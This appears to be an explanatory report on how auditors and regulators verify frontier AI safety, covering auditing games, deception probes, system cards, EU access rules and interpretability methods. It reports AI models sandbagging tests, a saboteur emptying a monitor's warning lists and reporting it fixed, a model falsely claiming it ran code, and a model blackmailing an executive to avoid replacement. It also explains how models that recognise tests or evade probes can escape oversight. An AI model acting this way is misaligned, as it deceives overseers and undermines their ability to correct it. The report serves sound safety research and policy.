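The probes did better than the people. The team had trained them on activations recorded while each model pretended to be an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised across many tests, both in the middle of the network and at its last layer, and no other model showed this pattern. After the game, the researchers could use the password, and Cedar's scores fell once it stopped sandbagging, so the probes had detected something real even though the model's transcripts looked innocent.

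The blue team saw the raised scores but did not act on them, partly because it could not be sure whether the probes had learned to recognise deception or something that merely accompanied it. This problem affects every interpretability method. The probes also gave false alarms. Harmless writing habits set them off on Baobab and Oak, which the team noticed but had no clean way to correct for. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small sample of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied sample.

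The probes failed on Oak, with scores no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team found out in time that they were unreliable. It told Oak to underperform, saw that the scores didn't rise as performance fell, and discarded the probes. A regulator could run the same check on a probe, provided that the model follows the instruction.

Retraining worked better than anything else. The blue team fine-tuned each model on a single correct solution to a test question and then gave it the rest of the test. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team changed its mind about Cedar. Retraining would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the gain from retraining can exaggerate how much a model was hiding. Retraining can also make a harmless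 model look suspicious, since Baobab, which was harmless, gained 10 points on a test of graduate-level science.

Retraining requires access to the weights, but it isn't interpretability, because nobody reads the activations and the evidence is still a test score. Audits with white-box access can therefore outperform audits without it even when interpretability contributes nothing. In this game, interpretability gave a correct signal about one of the two sandbagging models, but the auditors ignored it. Researchers later tried sparse autoencoders and found some suspicious features, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

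The game was too small to estimate error rates. It involved one blue team and ten models, five of them in an easier practice round. In that round the team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no harmless models. The rules also barred the red team from training models specifically to defeat probes and other methods that read internals. A hostile developer would not follow such a rule, and a sufficiently capable model might mislead both behavioural tests and internal readings.

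### Saboteurs caught without looking inside

Behavioural audits do much better when the model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They gave these and two harmless versions to Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits. Bowman had two hours and about 2,100 test transcripts that Petri had already produced. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others.

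This audit did not involve reading activations, and at least some of the sabotage could be recognised without tools such as sparse autoencoders. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI models for misbehaviour, emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it was fixed.

In a more revealing transcript, an employee without the authority to do so ordered the model to release another AI system outside the company. The model refused, but in the reasoning it wrote before answering, it referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might earn it more freedom later if this was a test. The reply alone would have counted in the model's favour. The auditors could read the motive in this case, but the case for examining activations is strongest when a model doesn't write its motive down.

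Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Petri almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but they didn't stand out in its overall report and average scores, which also covered thousands of other transcripts, many of them showing minor misbehaviour. As in AuditBench, the evidence was available but the conclusion didn't reflect it.

The result supports only the claim that Anthropic's audit would probably notice a Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit or to behave well when they recognised a test, and they name both as next steps. The game also did not test an outside auditor. Bowman works at Anthropic and knows what its normal work looks like, and the saboteurs mostly misbehaved on tasks resembling that work.

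### How often deception probes are right

The blue team's probes followed a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). For that paper, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately failing a safety test. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

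They also reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their probes reached 0.96 to 0.999.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful detector. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents at work, some of which had falsified their reports. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, in the same range as before. It caught 56.8% of the falsified records at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many honest agents, so it can overstate how well a detector works at the strict thresholds an auditor would need. The false-alarm rate was also per turn, so an honest agent would have many chances to be flagged during a long job.

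The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what the agents had done. The probe therefore detected text that GLM-4.7-Flash represents as falsification, and could not reveal anything Gemini had computed without acting on it. This could be convenient for an outside auditor, who would need only the records and a model whose weights are public, but the method is closer to a behavioural test of Gemini than to an examination of its internals.

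A further problem is that researchers usually get deceptive examples by telling a model to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated lies that a model told on instruction from those it told unprompted. On a measure like AUROC, the detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies but only between 0.53 and 0.72 on unprompted ones. Two of the four detectors scored 0.54 or below on unprompted lies, hardly better than guessing. The tests used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the larger model gave a better result with one kind of detector but not with the other.

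Verifiers care mostly about unprompted lies. One explanation for the gap is that the detectors learned to recognise a model following an instruction to deceive, which would explain their success on instructed lies. If so, the impressive early figures are little evidence that the detectors would catch a model with its own reasons to mislead an auditor.

### What Anthropic reports from inside its released models

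Developers release each major model with a system card, which is a technical report on how they built and tested the model. Anthropic's cards have included white-box analyses for some time. In one earlier analysis, Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale in records of the model's training. For more recent cards, it has used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at one token into a description in ordinary English.

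Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes how this works in practice. A Claude-based investigator reads a transcript alongside the autoencoder's descriptions and looks for places where the activations and the text disagree. Claude then groups the results into patterns, and people review them.

In one test, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make the user's major decisions and encouraging the user to turn to friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but the autoencoder described parts of it as a scored exercise. The transcript showed no sign of evaluation awareness until much later, when the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the whole scenario was a roleplay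 or a test of consistency.

In another case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and said that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. The model had no tools for running code, so an auditor could have caught this false statement from the transcript alone. The autoencoder's description of the activations at that point was that the model "never actually ran it". This is further evidence that the model represented the claim as false, which makes the statement closer to a lie than to a mistake.

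The model also appeared to choose some harmful actions before it wrote out its reasoning about them, and it took consequential steps that it represented the user as having approved when the user had not. In June 2026, Anthropic had similarly reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user while its activations indicated that it was aware of breaking a rule.

These findings did not change Anthropic's conclusions much. The company said they matched what it had observed in earlier models and judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. In the same card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but because of what the model did in a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because of the readings of its activations.

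Anthropic also did not use the model's internals to check whether it was sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. A grader model examined 800 transcripts from those tests and found no signs of sandbagging. In the sandbagging game, auditors had cleared Cedar by reading transcripts.

The analysis of internals also depended largely on behavioural monitoring, which had already flagged most of the transcripts, so a fault that left no trace in behaviour would probably not have been among them. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, taken before training had finished. A trained network generated the descriptions, which could misstate what the activations represent.

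The card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026, with one section on white-box analysis and another on testing by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes long commentaries on these cards, tentatively accepted Anthropic's view that the risk from misalignment remained low, but thought the company reaches its risk judgments by gathering a lot of data and then relying on intuition. If so, it's hard to say what researchers would have to find in a model's activations to change one of those judgments.

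Outside groups have checked developers' system cards more than the readings of models' internals. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how transparent and verifiable the reporting is and was not intended to evaluate the models themselves. METR assessed Mythos 5.1's capabilities, specifically how far the model could automate AI research.

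Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5.1 activations mentions no outside body that repeated the analysis. To repeat it, anyone else would need to get the early snapshot, the flagged transcripts and the autoencoder from Anthropic.

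## Why do today's rules rely on behavioural tests?

Anthropic chose to examine Mythos 5.1's activations and decided for itself what to publish about them. The main rules on frontier models require developers to look for dangers and report what they find, but developers can satisfy nearly all of these rules with test scores, transcripts and documents.

| Rule | Evidence it accepts | Who produces the evidence | Could a verifier get access to internals? |
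|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice | Tests, and a report justifying the release | The developer and, usually, outside evaluators | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents, then an official evaluation | The developer, then the European Commission or its experts | Yes, including the weights |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, a report on each new model, incident reports | The developer | No express right |
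| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The developer | No express right |
| White House Accord | Findings of internal teams and an outside auditor | The developer and the auditor | Only if the developer agrees |

### What developers have to show

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

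Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows it is complying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this presumption a strong incentive to sign.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer to send documents, chiefly a Model Report, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. It also gives the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. The chapter's examples of evaluation methods are question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, model organisms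 and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, none of which involves reading activations.

The list is not exhaustive, however, and an appendix mentions internals. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, its gradients (which show how a small change in one number would affect the output) and the raw scores it gives each possible next token. The same terms apply to outside evaluators, whom a developer must involve unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The Code therefore allows evidence from interpretability but does not require it. It also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, so if interpretability became a standard part of good evaluation, developers might have to use it even if the Code stayed the same.

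California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises its assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also report any critical safety incident within 15 days. The law prescribes no particular test and gives no state agency an express right to examine a model. But it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In such a case, the attorney general could presumably seek a court order for the company's internal evidence.

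New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws of their own. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August, leading AI companies accepted a new framework for government review of their models, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what evidence would satisfy the reviewers, which limits how much a successful review could reassure a rival, particularly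 a foreign one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It calls for four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee oversees everyone. The outside auditor thus assesses the company's controls, and could do so mostly from records and tests. The Accord creates no legal duties, so it gives no one a right to see a model's internals. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns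 day of accelerating ambition*.

### Can a regulator demand the weights?

Suppose the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its model refuses all requests for help with weapons. Under Article 91, the Commission can first ask the company for its documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. It can fine the company for incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power to request information as the foundation of the enforcement system, since the AI Office otherwise knows little about how a company trained its models.

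If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Article 93 then lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 92 entitles the Commission to access models "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software queries a model. Source code alone doesn't show how a model will behave, because the same code can run a model that refuses questions about weapons and one that answers them. The two models differ in their weights, which Article 92 does not mention, so a company could have argued that the Commission had no right to them.

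The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, removed most of this doubt. Access may now include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. It may extend to everything the company's own employees can see. With this access, the Commission's experts could train probes and patch activations. Access to the hosting infrastructure could also help them check that they are examining the model customers use, which would make it harder for a company to substitute a clean one.

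The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could see which prompts they tried and which layers they examined, and prepare its next model accordingly.

The Commission may request only access that is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so it would have to explain why it needed a model's weights if ordinary testing might answer the question. It has no obligation to look inside a model, and the regulation does not specify what findings from a probe or a feature would prove a violation. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it could count against people with recent experience of frontier models, who often gained it by working with developers.

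Article 92 is still the clearest evidence that the law does not bar regulators from examining a model's internals. Regulators in the EU, at least, can now do so, but they have no agreed way to draw a legal conclusion from what they find.

### How much access is "appropriate"?

Most evaluations in Europe will take place under the Code, where the amount of access depends on what counts as "appropriate". The Code has three standards that could qualify. "Best practice" is what developers generally accept as the best way to handle the risk, "the state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

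| Access level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without refusal training or safety filters; the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards | Best practice |
| AL2 | As AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, probabilities of output tokens, responses of safety filters | As AL1, plus technical settings and details of the developer's test methods | State of the art |
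| AL3 | As AL2, plus all activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses | As AL2, plus detailed contents of datasets and full internal test reports | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3.

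An evaluator could use probes or sparse autoencoders only at AL3. Charnock and colleagues classify some access to activations as grey-box, but they leave it out of AL2, their grey-box level. They put full access to activations at the top level because, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed frontier model. This classification considerably weakens the Code's reference to activations, because if activations count as "more innovative", a company that refuses to share them can claim to meet the state of the art.

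The lowest level has a related problem, since developers set best practice by what they do. If none of them shares activations, a company that refuses is only doing what the others do. Charnock and colleagues add that meeting best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code. They acknowledge that they relied on public information about current access and that others could read the Code differently. Their mapping does not bind the AI Office, which could decide that access to activations is necessary for a sufficiently dangerous model, whatever other companies do.

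Developers have sometimes given outside evaluators too little time, even though time is much less sensitive than access to weights. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator with so little time could make only limited use of activations, because training a probe and finding out what it has learned take longer than running an existing test.

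### Why rule-makers settled on behaviour

Today's rules rely on behavioural tests partly because they define risk mainly by what a model can do. The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of a model's "high-impact capabilities". Under the Code, developers must normally sort risks into measurable tiers based on capabilities, and may also include the model's tendencies. Behavioural tests are well suited to measuring capabilities. For example, to find out whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, testers can give novices the model and measure how much better they do, but nobody knows how to get the same answer from the model's activations.

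The Code also relies on tests to compare models. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer", and so skip outside evaluation, if it scores no higher than an accepted reference model on suitable benchmarks and there are no other grounds for concern. Developers can run the same benchmark on both models, but researchers would struggle to compare the models' features, because a feature in one may have no exact counterpart in the other.

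*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* by Seth and Sankarapu (2026) documents that behavioural testing also had established practitioners. The UK AI Security Institute tested more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, Apollo looks for scheming, and FAR.AI attacks safeguards. Nearly all the evidence they publish is behavioural. This supply of evaluators probably shaped the law, though this is an inference. The AI Act calls for standardised protocols, and interpretability had hardly any.

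Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use public benchmarks and shared tools to find obvious problems within one to three weeks, while more thorough work needs more time and supervision from the developer. This is good evidence that simple tests take less time and effort, but it doesn't show that lawmakers chose them for that reason.

The most important of the inferred reasons is probably that interpretability is immature. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, nine months before Marks and colleagues published their auditing game with four teams. In March 2025, the same month as the game, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. The Commission published the Code four months later. Its drafters could have read arguments for going further, such as Tlaie and Farrell's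 *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), but they had no accepted method to write into the text. The Code acknowledges that finding the most effective ways to ensure safety "remains an evolving challenge".

It is harder to say how much developers' resistance mattered. Developers usually give outsiders limited access, and both this practice and the possible reasons for it are well documented. Charnock and colleagues describe the risks of leaks, theft and reverse engineering, as well as the staff time needed to supervise visitors. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but do not say that companies blocked a stronger requirement. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that the rush to release models, competition between countries and the convenience of simple measures all favour quick tests. They offer this as a possible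 explanation for what they observe and do not claim to have proved it.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu mainly argue that governments now expect assurances that nobody can check. Their examples are assurances that a model has no hidden objective, that it shows no early signs of escaping human control, and that its ability to cause a catastrophe stays within bounds. They argue that behavioural tests cannot establish these things, for the same reason that no test record could tell Santos-Grueiro's two models apart. The "audit gap" is their term for the difference between the access these assurances require and the access verifiers have.

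To measure it, they coded 21 documents from around the world. Most are laws, codes and guidelines, but the set also includes a United Nations resolution, AI companies' own safety frameworks and a California bill that the governor vetoed. For each document, they recorded the level of access needed to produce the evidence it accepts, and compared that with the access independent evaluators could routinely get in 2024 and 2025. They rated a document green if evaluators had enough access, amber if secure arrangements could provide the missing access, and red if the necessary access was not in general use. Three documents were red and sixteen were amber. Singapore's testing framework was part green and part amber, and the UN resolution received no rating.

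The coding does not follow these rules consistently. Eight amber documents, including the Code of Practice, are said to need only behavioural access, which evaluators have, so by the definition they should be green. SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber, although the table lists the same access requirements for both (behavioural tests plus documents). A diagram in the same paper places SB 53 among the rules that need access to internals. The text also refers to four red documents, but the table has three.

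Seth and Sankarapu coloured the SB 53 row red because tests and documents cannot prove that a model has no hidden objectives. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and what it found, but not to prove that hidden objectives are absent. Seth and Sankarapu derive the stronger claim from what they call an "implicit technical assumption", that developers must be able to establish such things for the report to mean anything. Their colours therefore partly measure whether the evidence could support a claim they think the law implies, rather than how much access verifiers have.

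They checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They did not check the Code of Practice, and they coded it as purely behavioural although it refers to activations and gradients. They say California dropped civil penalties, but SB 53, which they did check, contains them. They also say that verifiers have only behavioural access under current law, which the Commission's July regulation has since made out of date. A lesser concern is that both authors work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company, so they may have a commercial interest in the field.

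They do test how much the result depends on their judgement. If five disputed amber rows were changed to green, meaning that ordinary tests can settle their claims, they say 17 of the 21 rows would still contain at least one claim that such tests can't settle. This does little to resolve doubts about whether the documents make such claims at all. They concede in an appendix that many of the rules may deliberately require companies to follow a good process without requiring proof of the outcome, as regulators often do elsewhere.

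The logical argument that a clean test record cannot rule out a hidden objective still holds, because it does not depend on the table. Seth and Sankarapu sensibly conclude that laws should distinguish claims that tests can settle from those they cannot, and should not treat a passed test as proof of the second kind. They also propose a pilot in which evaluators would add probes and activation patching to their existing work.

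They say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators regularly caught hidden objectives before release without any evidence from the models' internals. Anthropic's audit of models that sabotaged openly went some way towards this, but it did not test concealment, which is what their argument is about.

### When the model recognises the test

Concealment matters only if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The Code lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated as a potential source of systemic risk, and it requires developers to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. The techniques it suggests, such as better prompts, more computing time and fine-tuning, mainly draw out a model's abilities. They do less to reveal how the model would act if it believed that nobody was testing it.

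In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This is a correlation, and something that made a run seem real might also have made blackmail more likely.

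OpenAI and Apollo obtained more direct evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, they also found causal evidence that recognising a test makes covert actions less likely, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Apollo had a similar concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

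In these studies, the models wrote that they suspected they were being tested, so a careful reader of their reasoning could discount the results. This won't always work, since Mythos 5.1's activations showed signs of evaluation awareness long before its transcript did.

Interpretability could help here without proving that a model has no hidden objective. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed some internal representations connected with recognising a test and ran its behavioural tests again. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often. An evaluator could ask for both sets of results, and a large difference would suggest that the ordinary scores were too favourable. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the suppression might have missed part of the model's awareness that it was being tested. The suppression might also have changed the model in other ways,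 so even a large difference would not measure how the model behaves in real use.

### What tests and safety cases can settle

Defenders of the present rules can reply that regulators mostly need to know about capabilities, and that behaviour is the right evidence for those. Seth and Sankarapu agree that tests are enough to show that a capability is present, or that a model's bias or robustness meets a set standard. It is harder to show that a dangerous capability is absent, but fine-tuning helps, as it did with Cedar in the sandbagging game. Regulators could therefore get much better evidence about capabilities by requiring AL2, which includes fine-tuning.

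Tests can also give an upper limit on a model's failure rate. If evaluators draw n conversations at random from the model's real use and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. For a model that holds a million conversations a day, this still allows up to 1,000 failures daily, which may be tolerable for rude replies but not for working weapon designs. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, and evaluation awareness undermines that assumption.

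A developer can address what remains with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Code's Model Report already resembles one, since the developer has to justify its conclusion, leave a safety margin and state what would invalidate the argument. A safety case can be made without showing that the model has good intentions. In an approach known as AI control, the developer assumes that the model might be hostile and argues that it could not do serious harm anyway. A red team makes the model, or a stand-in for it, try to get past the monitoring and other safeguards, and the developer measures how often it succeeds. If it almost never does, it matters much less whether the model has a hidden objective.

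Seth and Sankarapu object that this limits the risk only while the safeguards hold, and that legal requirements often concern the model itself. The point about legal requirements is weak for the Code, whose test is whether the overall risk is acceptable once safeguards are counted. The point about safeguards is stronger, because the red team has to attack at least as well as the model could. That becomes harder to guarantee as models become more capable, and a model might hold back during the exercise. Seth and Sankarapu also doubt the common comparison with aircraft and medical devices. Engineers understand fairly well how those fail, and physics or chemistry limits what they can do, while frontier models have no such well-understood limits.

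A control argument also depends on who operates the safeguards. The AI Office can require a company to keep its monitoring on and fine it if it doesn't. A state checking a rival's military agents has no such power. The rival could remove the safeguards the day after an inspection, and then only the model's own dispositions would keep the model from breaking the agreement.

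## How can anyone tell whether an interpretability method works?

Anyone who relies on a model's own dispositions has to trust the method used to read them, and researchers have disagreed about what such methods show even in tiny networks. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism. A third study found both partly right. Lan and colleagues add that the two results were not comparable because the researchers had used inconsistent methods.

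### Two explanations of one small network

Each network had a single hidden layer. Its only task was to take two ways of rearranging five objects and name the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so a researcher can test all 14,400 ordered pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular set, such as all rearrangements that move the second object to fourth place. If it doesn't, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside that set.

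Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks of this kind and found both patterns in all of them. The earlier studies described real properties of single neurons, but neither explained how the neurons work together. It is therefore a little strong to call the studies contradictory, since each mistook part of the mechanism for the whole.

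Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller explanation and tested it by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each question, it calculates the right answer's minimum lead in the idealised network and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the difference, the real network must answer correctly. If the explanation is good, the program can prove high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every question.

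The fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and computing the guarantee was about three times faster than trying every input. The explanation based on groups guaranteed nothing for any network. The fuller explanation guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out not to work in the way it described. Wu and colleagues had a complete mathematical description of the task, yet they claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

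Wu and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of testing explanations. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation by changing a network's activations and observing the effect on its answers. Wu and colleagues made the same changes in a network that could not have worked as Stander and colleagues described, and the results pointed in the same direction. Such an experiment can refute an explanation, but it may provide only weak support for one that passes.

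### What activation patching measures

Nobody can yet write proofs like these for a frontier model, so researchers mostly rely on activation patching. In the exercise they have studied most, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary". The researcher corrupts the prompt, for instance by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. As with the bomb and cake questions, the researcher then restores one component's activations from the original run. Lan and colleagues give the score of component k as

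Δ_F(k) = F(M⁽ᵏ⁾(x_corr)) − F(M(x_corr)).

Here x_corr is the corrupted prompt, M is the model, and M⁽ᵏ⁾ is the model with component k restored. F measures how strongly the model favours the original answer, for example by the probability of "Mary". If restoring k raises F a lot, k probably helps produce that answer.

Researchers combine the high-scoring components into a circuit, a part of the network that they believe carries out the behaviour. High scores don't show that the circuit needs every component, so Lan and colleagues add a minimality condition. For every component k in the circuit C,

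E_D(M, C∖{k}) > E_D(M, C).

E_D is the mismatch between the circuit's behaviour and the whole model's on a set of prompts D, and C∖{k} is the circuit without k. Removing any component must increase the mismatch. (Lan and colleagues write F in both formulas, but the second makes sense only if F measures error there.) This condition can mislead when a network has backup components, because if one takes over when another stops working, the component that normally does the job looks unnecessary.

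The choice of F can decide whether a component appears to matter. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked at attention heads, which move information between tokens. Two of these heads push GPT-2 small away from the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant a score below −0.027. But on the corrupted prompts, "Mary" and its equivalents had an average probability of only 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no head could score much below −0.03. One of the two harmful heads scored −0.022, so it didn't count as important.

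Zhang and Nanda then measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names, known as the logit difference, which has no such floor. With this metric, the test found both heads.

How the input is corrupted matters just as much. To find where the larger GPT-2 XL stores facts, a researcher can ask where the Eiffel Tower is and then corrupt the question, either by adding random noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" or by replacing them with "Colosseum". With noise, there is a clear peak around layer 16, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact there. With replacement, the peak almost disappears. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. They recommend replacing words where possible, though they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

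Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit in which the choice of metric decides the outcome. Researchers claim to have found the components that make a medical model flag possible heart attacks. The auditors approve the prompts and reproduce the results. They then measure each component's effect by the logit difference instead of the probability of "urgent", and find that several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the study, although every number in it was correct.

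### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the John and Mary task preserved 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable settings. Some settings gave more than 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave less than 0%, meaning it preferred the wrong name. The score also depended on whether they averaged before or after calculating the percentages. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same method.

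Part of this variation arises because the tests measure different things. Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carries, including information common to all the prompts, such as that the next word should be a name. The circuit must then compute that a name comes next. Replacing the activation with its average over similar prompts keeps this shared information, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it.

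The same ambiguity affects tests in which researchers know the right answer because they built the network themselves. Three automatic methods had earlier failed to recover the full circuits of two such networks. The circuits treated as correct contained every connection that mattered when activations were set to zero, but the methods looked for connections that mattered when activations were replaced with those from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

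A test can also overstate a circuit's accuracy by keeping connections that aren't part of the proposed circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two ways of testing a circuit. One keeps only the chosen connections, while the other keeps every outgoing connection from any component where a chosen connection starts. The second test made a circuit appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

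### Would two analysts report the same thing?

A regulator needs to know whether these choices change the conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to document the systems' general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts who used circuits to write this documentation would submit the same account.

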